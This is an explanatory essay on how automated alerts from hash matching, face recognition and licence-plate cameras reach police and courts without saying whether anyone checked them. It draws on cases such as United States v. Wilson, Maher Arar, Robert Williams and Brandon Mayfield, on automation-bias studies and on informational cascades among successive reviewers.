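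According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, the tipline received 21.3 million reports that year, containing 61.8 million files. Only 48 percent of the images and 28 percent of the videos were unique, and pictures of one child have appeared in submissions more than 1.4 million times over 20 years. *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues, 2024) points out that hundreds of reports may also concern the same offender. NCMEC's systems recognise files that its staff have already labelled, so the staff don't have to view them again and have more time for new material.

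### Whether anyone had opened the file

In June 2015 Google's software identified four of Luke Wilson's email attachments as apparent child abuse material. Their hashes, short strings of characters computed from each file, matched hashes on a list. An employee had added each hash to the list after viewing the picture and judging it illegal. Google automatically sent NCMEC a report with the files and the label "A1", one of four categories that the industry uses.

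Nobody at Google or NCMEC opened Wilson's files. A police officer in San Diego opened them without a warrant and used what he saw to obtain warrants for Wilson's email account and home. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that the officer's search was unconstitutional and vacated Wilson's conviction.

American police may repeat a search that a private person has already carried out, but they generally need a warrant to go further. In a 1980 case, the Supreme Court ruled against FBI agents who had watched films without a warrant, although the boxes described what was on them. The Ninth Circuit compared the A1 label to the writing on those boxes. The San Diego officer had a label for pictures that no one in the chain had seen, and the court reasoned that until he looked, the files were at most "suspected" child pornography.

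The ruling is about privacy and doesn't mean that a person's glance is always better evidence than a hash match. If a file is an exact copy of one that a trained employee examined carefully, the match may be more reliable than a tired reviewer's judgment. The government argued that Google's scan "equates to a full-color, high-definition view" of the files, but it hadn't shown that the files were exact copies of ones an employee had seen. Google seemed to have kept only the hashes, and nobody could identify the employee who had seen the originals.

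"Reviewed by a human" can therefore mean that someone opened this file, or only that someone once opened a file that appears to match it. If software has judged a picture to be new abuse material, nobody may have looked at it. A police officer needs to know which happened.

A fuller record of where the alert came from might have saved the prosecution. In the warrant application, the officer left out the A1 label and didn't explain how Google had identified the pictures. Both the trial court and the appeals court thought more information about Google's screening might have justified a warrant without anyone opening the files first.

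Other courts disagree about the law. A California appeals court had already approved the search of the same four pictures, and Inside Privacy's *Ninth Circuit's Interpretation of Private Search Exception to the Fourth Amendment* (2021) describes growing tension among the federal appeals courts.

### The boxes that platforms leave blank

The CyberTipline's form for platforms has a box marked "File Viewed by Company". Platforms often don't say whether anyone has viewed a file, according to *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System*, the Stanford Internet Observatory's summary of research by Grossman and colleagues. The researchers interviewed 66 people, including police officers, platform employees, prosecutors and defence lawyers.

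A blank box could mean that nobody looked at the file, or that someone looked and the platform's software didn't record it. NCMEC has to assume that nobody looked. Staca Shehan, a vice-president of NCMEC, said in a 2024 news story carried by AOL that "if the company has not indicated" that it viewed a file, "we cannot open it". Police may then need a warrant to find out what the picture is, and getting one can add days or weeks.

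Platforms also often leave blank the box for memes, meaning illegal pictures that some people share because they are outraged by them or think they are funny. Platform staff may not open each copy, partly to avoid seeing it again, so the police receive a report that looks like any other. Grossman and colleagues found that an officer may have two nearly identical reports, each about one person uploading one file. Investigating one leads nowhere, while investigating the other reveals that the uploader is abusing a child.

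NCMEC can't easily tell platforms which boxes matter most, because in 2016 another federal appeals court held that it is a government entity or agent. If NCMEC directs what platforms look for or report, courts may treat the platforms' searches as government searches and throw out the evidence. The Stanford Internet Observatory therefore suggested that a different organisation publish the list of important boxes. The Observatory's interviews explain why platforms leave boxes blank, but they don't measure how often a blank box delayed the rescue of a child.

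One problem it described has eased. Platforms then had to preserve reported material for only 90 days, and the material was often gone by the time police asked for more. Platforms must now preserve it for one year, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 18 Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, a summary of the current law.

### More than a million reports from Amazon

In 2025 Amazon scanned material from the public web before using it to train AI models, and the scan produced 1,098,047 reports to the CyberTipline. None of them helped the police, because they contained no location or suspect, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026). According to NCMEC, an Amazon representative said the company had deliberately designed its systems not to keep information about the content or the user.

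NCMEC counted these among its reports with a link to generative AI because Amazon had found the material in AI training data. None of Amazon's reports involved AI-generated material, as Techdirt's *Six Months Of 'AI CSAM Crisis' Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* explains, drawing on Bloomberg's reporting. But HSToday's *Surge in Online Crimes Against Children Driven by AI* relayed NCMEC's mid-year figures as a rise in "GAI-related exploitation" from 6,835 reports to 440,419, which readers could easily take to mean pictures made by AI.

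Most of the reports didn't involve abuse material either. Amazon (2026) told the committee's chairman, Senator Chuck Grassley, that people who reviewed the files had confirmed only 4,376 reports, about 1 in 250. The company retracted the other 1,093,671. It had been scanning for known abuse material, which is also the general aim of Google's hash matching. Amazon's errors show that police can't assume a software match is nearly certain without knowing how that company's software works, though they don't show that Google's matches were wrong.

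Some of the published figures reflect the retraction. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (March 2026) gave 1.5 million AI-linked reports for 2025, including 1.1 million from Amazon. NCMEC's *Generative AI* now gives "more than 400,000", but NCMEC's annual tipline report uses the 1.5 million figure.

An undated letter to Congress from the End OSEAC Coalition, which campaigns against online child abuse and counts NCMEC among its members, goes further by saying that each of the more than 21 million reports of 2025 "represents a real child". The abuse is real and widespread, but the letter treats a count of alerts as a count of victims. Amazon's false positives alone equal about 5 percent of the 2025 total, and many of the remaining reports are repeat reports of the same pictures.

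Amazon now has people confirm such findings before reporting them and includes web addresses and file names in its reports, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley's Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results* (2026).

### Why investigators complained about Meta's tips

Police have complained most publicly about Meta, which sent nearly 11 million reports in 2025. Investigators closed 28 percent of Facebook reports and 36 percent of Instagram reports because the reports lacked the information needed to open a case, according to The Washington Times (2026). An investigator also testified about useless tips at the trial in New Mexico's child safety case against Meta, which ended with the company owing $942 million, according to the New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026).

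AI moderation was only one of several causes. In a letter to Grassley, Meta (2026) acknowledged that it had sent a burst of duplicate and near-duplicate reports in mid-2025, after it expanded automatic scanning on Instagram. It also pointed to a 2024 law that widened what platforms must report, and said that a coding error at NCMEC had been sending low-priority reports straight to the task forces. Correcting that error cut the number of reports reaching the task forces that didn't involve abuse material by about 45 percent. Investigators had no way to tell which of these causes had filled their inboxes.

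Meta's age-prediction software sometimes classifies a user who claims to be an adult as probably a child, and Meta reports suspected exploitation on that basis. Police told the company that its reports didn't explain the classification, so they didn't have enough information to persuade a judge to authorise a request for records. Meta now describes the technology, includes the user's profile text and sends at least 30 messages from a text conversation, in case the user mentions their age.

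In December 2025 it also added a label, "Age Assertion Discrepancy", for cases where the software flags a user as a possible child but the user claims to be an adult and nothing in the profile or conversation shows otherwise. An officer can tell from the label that the only evidence of the user's age is a machine's prediction. Gun alerts could carry a similarly short label, such as "software only, nobody has confirmed".

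In August 2026, NCMEC told Grassley that all eight companies he had questioned, including Meta and Amazon, had significantly improved their reports. The Senate Judiciary Committee credits his inquiry with the improvement, but its announcement includes no new figures for the share of reports that police can use.

### When an AI company reports its own users

Companies that run chatbots and image generators also send reports to the CyberTipline. In 2025 it received more than 30,000 about users who had uploaded a file and typed instructions to try to make abuse material. Another 133,000 or more mentioned generative AI without enough detail to show how anyone had used it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee. NCMEC originally judged more than 90 percent of the reports from X.AI, Elon Musk's AI company, to be unusable because they contained so little information about the user. The company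 later resubmitted them with more information, and it now includes any instructions the user typed to generate an image, so an officer can see what the user asked for as well as what the software produced.

Threats of violence don't go through this system, so each company sets its own rules. OpenAI said in 2025 that trained staff review conversations in which a user seems to be planning to harm others. If they find an imminent threat of serious physical harm, the company may tell the police.

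The Tumbler Ridge attacker had used ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. British Columbia is suing OpenAI for not alerting the authorities. The company has said that it banned the attacker's account in June 2025 over violent content and considered telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, but found no credible and imminent plan. After the attack, OpenAI told the Canadian government that it would refer such an account under its revised rules. It had also found a second account, and connected both accounts to the same person only after the police released the attacker's name.

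A lower threshold for referrals will send the police more conversations from people who are writing fiction, joking or venting. To tell these apart from real plans, officers need the user's own words and enough of the surrounding conversation. They also need to know whether an employee read the conversation and whether the reviewers disagreed. They learn little more from "Banned for violent content" than the officer in San Diego learned from A1. Police who receive no referral also can't tell whether a company saw nothing alarming or saw something just below its threshold.

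### Maher Arar and the label that crossed a border

Police officers can leave the uncertainty out of a report even when no software is involved. In October 2001 the Royal Canadian Mounted Police watched Maher Arar, a Syrian-born Canadian engineer, meet at an Ottawa café with a man they were investigating. Arar became a "person of interest", meaning someone they wanted to know more about. But when the police asked American customs officers to look out for Arar and his wife, Monia Mazigh, they described the couple as "Islamic Extremist individuals" suspected of links to al-Qaeda. Dennis O'Connor, the judge who led Canada's public inquiry, found in 2006 that the police had no basis for this description.

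An American officer who read that description couldn't tell that it was based on little more than a meeting at a café. "He met a man we are investigating, and we know little else about him" would have been accurate and almost as short.

The Canadian police later gave American agencies their entire investigation file on computer discs, without first checking it for accuracy or attaching the usual written conditions on its use. They also told the Americans that Arar had been near Washington on 11 September 2001, when in fact he had been in San Diego.

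American officials detained Arar at a New York airport in September 2002 and sent him to Syria by way of Jordan. His Syrian jailers held him for almost a year and tortured him. O'Connor found no evidence that Arar had committed any offence or threatened Canada's security, and concluded that the Americans had very likely relied on the Canadian information. The United States declined to take part in the inquiry, so he couldn't establish exactly how American officials had used the information, or whether written conditions would have stopped them.

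O'Connor recommended that the police check information for relevance, reliability and accuracy before sharing it, and always attach written conditions. In January 2007 Canada apologised to Arar and paid him 10.5 million Canadian dollars, but the United States kept him on its watchlist. American officials said they had information independent of what Canada had sent, but they didn't publish it. Nobody outside the American agencies could check whether that information came from a second source or from the original Canadian label.

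## Why the last recipient treats a lead as a fact

American officials had little chance to check what the Canadian police told them about Maher Arar. Detectives with a possible face match usually have time and written instructions to check it, but some arrest the person without checking.

### How a face search produces a name

A face search after a crime gives a trained examiner a list of candidates, and an investigator should then look for other evidence against anyone the examiner picks. In tests described in *Police use of facial recognition*, the software that searches Britain's custody photographs found the right person in 99 percent of searches when that person was in the database. If the culprit isn't in the database, every face on the list belongs to someone else. Brooke Lima, a public defender in St. Louis, described that city's system as "a search engine that is determined to give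 you a result" in The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025).

The examiner's job is hard because the software has already picked out people who look alike. In Michigan, the state's software returned hundreds of possible matches for a man filmed stealing watches. The examiner chose Robert Williams, who was innocent, and Detroit police arrested him. She later explained under oath that she "loved" features such as the thickness of his lips.

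Police forces know that a lead can be mistaken for a fact, so they attach a warning. The International Association of Chiefs of Police calls a search result "a strong clue, and nothing more". *Facial Recognition*, a question-and-answer page from the New York police (NYPD), explains that a match does not establish probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest. In 2019, NYPD examiners received 9,850 requests and found 2,510 possible matches, so they don't pass on a name for every request.

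### "100% match"

The Washington Post identified 75 American police departments that use face recognition, and 40 of them shared records of cases that had led to arrests. In 17 departments, the records had too little detail to show whether officers had looked for other evidence. Fifteen of the other 23 had arrested people without any independent evidence linking them to the crime, in most cases against department rules. In one report, police called an uncorroborated result a "100% match". In another, they wrote that officers had used the software to "immediately and unquestionably" identify a suspected thief.

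These figures count departments, not arrests, so a department that broke the rule once counts the same as one that breaks it every week. The departments that shared their records may also not be typical.

British police have made similar arrests. Early in 2026, officers handcuffed Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer, at his home in Southampton over a burglary in Milton Keynes, 100 miles away. They held him for almost ten hours, although he offered evidence that he had been in work meetings in Southampton on the day of the burglary. Wilding and Booth report in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary* that Choudhury thought the man in the footage looked about ten years younger than him, with lighter skin and no beard.

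Thames Valley Police told Choudhury that the arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology", but a spokesperson said the arrest was lawful and based on the officers' own visual assessment after the match. Research for the Home Office found that, at certain settings, the software produced false positives for 4.0 percent of Asian faces and 0.04 percent of white ones. The two statements could both be true, because an officer who compares the pictures after a match may see a resemblance that the software has already selected for.

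Choudhury's photograph was in the database only because police had wrongly arrested him in 2021, after someone attacked him. Police have now taken a second photograph, and he fears it will lead to more false matches.

Nobody knows how many people police have wrongly arrested after a face search. The highest recent American count is 15, from the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest Due to False Facial Recognition* (June 2026). The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counted at least nine as of March. Both counts are minimums, because police and prosecutors rarely reveal that they used the software. New York's police say they know of no false arrest in their city, but *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability* (Vagle, 2026) cites a 2025 news report of one.

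The table shows five of the American cases. The details of Robert Dillon's arrest come from Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*. The claim about Angela Lipps's arrest comes from her lawsuit, as reported by McConvey (2026) in *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman who spent six months in jail*.

| Person arrested | What police added to the match | What pointed the other way |
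|---|---|---|
| Nijeer Parks | An officer who had seen the suspect thought the face matched | DNA and fingerprints from the scene |
| Christopher Gatlin | The victim chose his photograph | The victim had first chosen another man |
| Jason Vernau | Nothing that tied him to the fraud | The time of the bank transaction |
| Robert Dillon | A restaurant employee chose his photograph | Plate readers had not recorded his car nearby |
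| Angela Lipps | Nothing, according to her lawsuit | Proof that she was in another state |

Vernau's case is different because the software was right. He was the man in the picture, but he was cashing a legitimate cheque at the Miami bank where a fraud took place the same day. The bank had sent police the wrong clip. A face match can at best show who is in a picture, and the police still have to find out whether that person did anything wrong.

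### When the number plate matches but the car isn't stolen

Number plates should be easier to check than faces, since anyone can compare two short strings of letters and digits. Police in Roseville, California, reviewed 1,427 alerts about stolen cars and cars linked to serious crimes. They found that the cameras, supplied by Flock Safety, had misread the plate in 1,011 of them (71 percent). Carscoops' *This City's AI License Plate Cameras Were Wrong 7 Out Of 10* dates the alerts to 2023 and 2024. Flock blamed older hardware and the city's unusual choice to mount the cameras high, far from traffic and facing the backs of cars.

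Flock also says that its system is 99 percent accurate, which is compatible with Roseville's figures. Suppose cameras read a million plates, 20 of them on wanted cars, and misread 1 percent, or about 10,000. If 1 in 200 of those misreads matches a plate on the wanted list, the cameras raise about 50 false alerts and 20 true ones, so 71 percent of the alerts are misreads. These numbers are invented, but they show the same base-rate effect as the station's gun alerts.

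None of Roseville's misreads led to a stop or an arrest. A dispatcher compares the photograph with the listed plate and asks the agency that listed it whether police still want the car. An officer then has to see the actual plate and read it to the dispatcher before stopping anyone. TechSpot's *One California town found Flock's license plate cameras were wrong* (2026) points out that California does not require this. The department reported these results itself, but they suggest that officers can handle a very unreliable alert safely if checking it is a fixed part of their routine.

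An alert can also mislead when the camera reads the plate correctly. The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026) examined two months of alerts from cameras inside police cars. In 161 cases, officers confirmed that the plate matched the list, but the car turned out not to be stolen. Over the same period, alerts helped police recover 337 stolen cars. One cause of the errors is that a plate can stay on the list after police have found the car. The inspector general counted alerts and warned that the records of what officers did were incomplete, so TechSpot's description of the 161 cases as innocent people whom police pulled over may be wrong.

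In June 2026, four police cars boxed in Joel Feder, a motoring journalist, and his wife in a car park in Plymouth, Minnesota. The officers had their hands on their guns. They had been tracking the Range Rover he was testing for days, as Feder (2026), in *How Flock Cameras Wrongly Tracked Me for Days Over 'Stolen' Plates*, recounts. The alert had gone wrong in several steps:

| Stage | What the record or message contained |
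|---|---|
| What happened | Someone lost plate 34 03 DTM at a photo shoot in Los Angeles |
| Police record | Plate 34 DTM, stolen |
| Flock's cameras | A match for 34 DTM |
| Feder's actual plate | 34 10 DTM |

Jalopnik's *Auto Journalists Harassed By Cops Just A Result Of Flock Cameras Working* (2026) traces the faulty entry to a report made to the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department. The entry went into an FBI database that feeds plate readers from several companies, according to The Drive's *Flock's CEO Wants Zero Wrongful Stops*.

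The Plymouth officers worked out the mistake within about an hour, but their verdict didn't reach other police. One of them told Feder to drive straight home, because police in the next town would probably get the same alert. In July an officer in Nebraska stopped a second journalist, whose plate was 34 08 DTM. That stop lasted 90 minutes, partly because the car had never been sold and so wasn't in the officer's database (Esterdahl, 2026, *Flock Camera AI Screw-Up Led to My 90-Minute Police Traffic Stop*).

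*On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Flock's communications chief, Joshua Thomas, as saying of the software, "It was asked, can you find this? And it did find that." Thomas blamed the people who had entered too little information. He added that police want alerts for partial plates because that is sometimes all they have, and that Flock trains officers to compare the numbers themselves.

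Thomas is right that the first error was human, and partial matches are useful. But the alert apparently didn't distinguish a partial match from a full one. If it had included the words "partial match, check the full plate", the officers in Plymouth would have known what to look for. The Institute for Justice (2026), a law firm that campaigns for civil liberties, found at least 27 cases since 2018 in which plate readers led police to the wrong people. In one, officers in Arkansas held a couple at gunpoint while their six-week-old baby sat in the back of the car.

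### Do people trust machines too much?

Automation bias is the most common explanation for these mistakes, and experiments show that it exists. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick asked students to monitor instruments in a simulated cockpit. Some had a computer that flagged events needing a response. When the computer did not flag an event, students who had one missed the event 41 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for students without a computer. When the computer gave a wrong instruction, they followed it 65 percent of the time, although the other instruments showed it was wrong.

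Professionals make the same mistake. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists breast scans with a suggested rating that supposedly came from AI. The table shows how often they rated the scans correctly.

| Radiologists' experience | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| High | 82% | 46% |

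Experience helped, but even the most experienced group misread more than half of the scans that came with wrong suggestions. Other studies found smaller effects. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt's 2012 review *Automation bias* pooled a few studies of software that advises doctors and found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26 percent compared with no advice.

The experiment closest to a face search involved fingerprints. In a 2012 study described by The Washington Post, examiners received lists of possible matches from a computer and were more likely to wrongly declare a print a match when it was near the top. An examiner who works through faces in order of similarity could easily make the same mistake.

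It's less clear that people trust machines more than they trust each other. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. Most of the other experiments compared advice from a computer with no advice, so this result doesn't contradict them. It suggests that a dispatcher who hears "a reviewer thinks it's a gun" may be just as uncritical as one who hears that software flagged a possible gun.

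None of these participants was deciding whether to arrest someone. The arrests are consistent with automation bias, especially Parks's, since police had DNA and fingerprints that pointed to someone else. But police may also ignore such evidence because they want to close a case, and the records rarely show which reason mattered.

### Time pressure, and trust in an earlier check

Time pressure is a poor explanation for the face recognition cases. St. Louis police interviewed the victim eight months after the attack for which they arrested Gatlin. Even the officers in Plymouth had days to look at the photograph in Flock's app, and it clearly showed the extra digits.

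Haste is a more plausible cause when an alert appears on a screen in a moving police car. In Los Angeles, the alert doesn't initially show why a plate is on the list, so officers have to look it up. They often approach flagged cars with extreme caution or order people out at gunpoint. But the inspector general didn't compare hurried checks with slow ones, so the figures can't show how many of the 161 mistaken alerts haste made worse.

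There is better evidence that people rely on a check they think someone else has made or will make. After Williams's arrest, Michigan's state police said they send out names and depend on investigators to corroborate them. Detroit's investigators had relied partly on the state examiner's choice. Each side could treat the other as the safeguard. Similarly, the officers sent to Kenwood High School had reason to assume that someone had seen a weapon.

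The same thing seems to have happened to Lipps, a Tennessee woman who spent more than five months in jail over bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited. Vagle reports that police there admitted "a few errors", including relying on a "partner agency" that had used the AI tools. The software's maker had said that police must corroborate its results independently.

Paperwork can hide the missing check from the next reader. The police complaint against Gatlin stated only that he "has been identified" in an assault caught on video. A judge who read that sentence couldn't tell whether a friend had recognised him or software had picked him from more than 250,000 photographs. In an Indiana case, a detective wrote of using the software to "positively identify the female suspect", according to the ACLU's *Police Say a Simple Warning Will Prevent Face Recognition Wrongful Arrests* (2024).

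These cases show what people wrote and did, but not what they believed. An officer who knew that nobody had checked the lead could have written the same words.

### Why a line-up can't confirm a face match

Many detectives do look for more evidence, but wrongly rely on a photo line-up, in which they put the software's candidate with five other people and ask a witness to choose. At least seven of the people wrongly arrested in the United States were in a line-up because face recognition had flagged them, according to INCLO's *Facial recognition technology keeps making the same mistakes*, which cites the ACLU.

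The software chose the candidate because he looked like the culprit, and the witness is judging the same resemblance. "Of course they're going to pick him," Gary Wells, a psychologist who studies eyewitnesses, told the Post.

Such a line-up adds little, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a suspect has a 20 percent chance of being guilty, and the witness would pick the suspect 60 percent of the time if the suspect were guilty.

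| How police found the suspect | Chance the witness picks him if innocent | Likelihood ratio | Chance of guilt after the pick |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tip that had nothing to do with his looks | 6% | 10 | 71% |
| A face search | 50% | 1.2 | 23% |

The witness is equally honest and sure in both rows. A detective who knows only that "the witness picked him out" may think the case is strong in both.

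A detective can also pass on their confidence through the line-up. Michael Feldman, the security guard whom police thought Gatlin had attacked, had a brain injury and told officers he remembered very little. At first he put Gatlin's photograph on the discard pile and pointed to another man. The detectives didn't accept this, and one encouraged him to imagine the last two men in a stocking cap. He then chose Gatlin, and the detective said "Okay!" and had him sign the photograph. The identification was the only evidence police had besides the face search. Gatlin spent 16 months in jail before a judge threw out the identification and prosecutors dropped the case. He was held that long partly because he had cut off an ankle monitor while on conditional release.

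Good corroboration has to come from evidence other than the face. Phone records, fingerprints or a work rota can show that the software's candidate was somewhere else, even if he looks exactly like the culprit.

### Warnings that officers can ignore

Detroit adopted a policy in September 2019 stating, partly in capital letters, that a face match was not a positive identification. In February 2023 its officers arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking she hadn't committed. They had a face match, and a witness had chosen her from a line-up, which looks like the "further investigation" the policy called for.

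The warnings didn't prevent these arrests, and the ACLU concludes from such cases that warnings don't work. But a list of wrongful arrests leaves out the officers who read the warning, checked an alibi and dropped the case. No study has counted those officers, so nobody knows how often a warning helps. A warning still seems too weak to be the only protection, because an officer can ignore it without consequence.

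Detroit's 2024 settlement with Williams has more force. The city paid him $300,000 and agreed that officers must have independent evidence before they seek an arrest warrant for someone identified by face recognition. The most important term bars officers from building a line-up on a face match alone, which closes the gap in the old policy. The agreement also requires an audit of cases going back to 2017, and a federal court can enforce it for four years.

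There is little evidence yet of the settlement's effect. The three Detroit cases that the ACLU describes all came before it, but wrongful arrests can take years to become public, so the list may not yet include newer ones.

American courts may impose a similar rule more widely. Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 for cheque fraud, although he wasn't at the bank at the time. In November 2026 a federal judge ruled that the constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The judge refused to dismiss the case or give the detective immunity at this stage, but did not decide whether the detective did anything wrong.

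According to Osorio's complaint, Florence already had a policy of treating matches only as leads. The Post had found four earlier arrests made there without independent corroboration, and the local prosecutor had defended letting officers "use common sense". Officers have a stronger reason to check a match if they could personally owe damages than if they have only read a policy.

### European rules on scores and second checks

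Under European law, it matters whether the person who makes the final decision is really deciding anything. In December 2023 the European Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender had refused a woman a loan, and she wanted to know how SCHUFA had calculated her score. The company argued that it only supplied scores and that its customers made the decisions.

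The court disagreed. EU data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that seriously affect people, and the court held that calculating a score can itself be such a decision if someone else "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to sign a contract. Otherwise a lender could avoid the rules by having an employee approve whatever the score implied. The applicant would also be unable to get an explanation from anyone, because the lender wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

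The test is therefore how much the last person relies on the score, whatever their job title. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to a refusal almost every time. A police force could apply the same test to itself by counting how often its officers decide against a match.

The judgment doesn't govern face searches, because a separate EU law covers data police use to investigate crime. That law also restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, but the court wasn't interpreting it. In 2025 the court used similar reasoning to strengthen people's right to an explanation of automated credit decisions. It is harder to find out whether lenders now overrule scores more often.

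Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them and stay aware of automation bias. For systems that identify people at a distance by their faces or other physical features, it also prohibits anyone from acting on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

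The check doesn't apply to police, border or asylum authorities where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. It also doesn't cover number-plate readers or gun detectors, because they don't identify people by their bodies. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them until 2 December 2027, so there is no record of how well they work.

Two checks would catch some careless mistakes, particularly if the second person doesn't know what the first decided. But the Act requires them to verify the identification and doesn't explicitly require either to look for evidence beyond the pictures. Two trained officers could compare Choudhury's photograph with the burglar's, both see a resemblance, and never ask where Choudhury was on the day of the burglary.

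## Whether the next reviewer should see the last verdict

If two officers check a face match and the second knows the first has confirmed it, the second may simply agree. An officer who doesn't know the first verdict has to compare the pictures properly.

But hiding a verdict also withholds evidence about whether the alert is real. In the worked example of a million camera scans, a second reviewer who doesn't know about a dismissal would put the chance of a weapon at 0.9 percent instead of 0.05 percent. The principal at Kenwood High School raised the alarm without knowing that the alert had been dismissed.

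### How sensible reviewers come to ignore what they see

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change in Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) describes how even careful people can end up copying each other. In an informational cascade, a person's best choice after seeing what others did is to follow them, whatever the person's own information suggests.

Suppose five reviewers each glimpse an object from a different angle. There is a 50 percent chance that it is a gun, and each reviewer's impression is right 70 percent of the time. They give their verdicts in turn, and each sees the earlier verdicts but not the impressions behind them. Each chooses the more likely answer, or trusts their own impression if the odds are even. The object is a gun, but the first two reviewers get the wrong impression from their angles.

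| Reviewer | Own impression | Chance of a gun, from earlier verdicts | Chance after adding own impression | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No gun | 50% | 30% | No gun |
| 2 | No gun | 30% | 16% | No gun |
| 3 | Gun | 16% | 30% | No gun |
| 4 | Gun | 16% | 30% | No gun |
| 5 | Gun | 16% | 30% | No gun |

The third reviewer thinks the object looks like a gun but says "no gun", because the two earlier verdicts outweigh one impression. The fourth knows that the third would have said "no gun" either way, so the third verdict adds no information, and the fourth faces the same odds as the third did. An officer who hears that five people found no gun will be reassured, although three of the five thought they saw one. Someone who knew all five impressions would put the chance of a gun at 70 percent.

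With these figures, a long line of reviewers settles on the wrong answer about 16 percent of the time. That is better than one person's 30 percent error rate, but a majority vote of 11 people who judged separately would be wrong only 8 percent of the time.

Cascades are also fragile, and Bikhchandani and colleagues used this to explain sudden changes in mass behaviour. All five verdicts depend on two impressions, so one clear picture from another camera could overturn them. The cascade would also have stopped if the third reviewer had written, "It looked like a gun to me, but two colleagues say it isn't." The fourth would then have faced even odds and said "gun".

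Real reviewers don't calculate like this, and most wouldn't treat a missed gun and a false alarm as equally bad. But the example shows that a manager can't prevent copying just by hiring conscientious people.

### Two reviewers who make the same mistake

A second check loses most of its value when the second reviewer copies the first. If the first reviewer passes 2 percent of false alerts, 20 out of 1,000 get through. An equally good and fully independent second reviewer passes 2 percent of those 20, which leaves an average of 0.4 per 1,000. If the second reviewer always copies the first, all 20 still get through.

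Most pairs of reviewers fall somewhere in between, even if they never see each other's verdicts, because a misleading picture can fool both. If the second reviewer judges separately but is fooled by one in five of the pictures that fooled the first, 4 of the 20 false alerts get through. That is ten times the 0.4 that simple multiplication gives.

A second reviewer who hasn't seen the first verdict is best at catching errors that come from chance or a careless look. *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* cites earlier studies in which examiners sometimes changed their own decisions about the same prints, even when nothing in the situation was likely to bias them. But hiding the first verdict can't help when the picture is misleading. At the railway station, a view from a second camera might help in that case.

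### How the FBI matched Brandon Mayfield to a bag in Madrid

On 11 March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Spanish police found fingerprints on a bag of detonators in a stolen van and shared pictures of the prints through Interpol. The FBI searched databases covering more than 47 million people. One computer search returned 20 candidates, with Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, ranked fourth. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006) describes what followed.

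The person who had left the print wasn't in the database, so every candidate was wrong. But Mayfield's print was unusually similar to it. As many as ten of the features that examiners used to match the print to Mayfield also matched the person who left it.

| Who compared the prints | What they knew beforehand | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| First FBI examiner | The computer had listed this candidate | Match |
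| FBI verifier | A colleague had found a match | Match |
| FBI unit chief | Both colleagues had found a match | Match |
| Spanish police | The FBI had found a match | No match |
| Expert appointed by the court | The court wanted the FBI's match reviewed | Match |

Before the laboratory reported a match, at least two other FBI examiners looked at the prints informally. One found the comparison too difficult to finish in the time available. Another was worried about several differences and may have mentioned this in passing.

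The FBI watched Mayfield around the clock and secretly searched his home and office, but found nothing linking him to the bombings. On 13 April, Spanish police reported that their comparison was negative. Two days later the FBI Laboratory was still "absolutely confident", although it had not yet found out why the Spanish disagreed. The upper left part of the print didn't match Mayfield's. FBI examiners explained that part as a separate touch, perhaps by someone else, while the Spanish examiners counted it as evidence against a match.

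The unit chief flew to Madrid to explain the FBI's reasoning, and the Spanish agreed to look again. The FBI's representative there wrote that they "seemed satisfied" with the identification. Two Spanish officials later denied this. The FBI then told a judge that the Spanish findings had been preliminary and "not consistent" with its own, but that it believed the Spanish now "felt satisfied". So although the Spanish police had reported a negative result, the judge read about a disagreement that seemed almost over.

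After journalists began asking about an American suspect, the FBI arrested Mayfield on 6 May as a material witness, someone whose testimony a court may need. On 19 May the court's expert, Kenneth Moses, testified that the print was Mayfield's. The same day, the Spanish police told the FBI that the print belonged to Ouhnane Daoud, an Algerian. Mayfield went home the next day after two weeks in custody, and the FBI later apologised.

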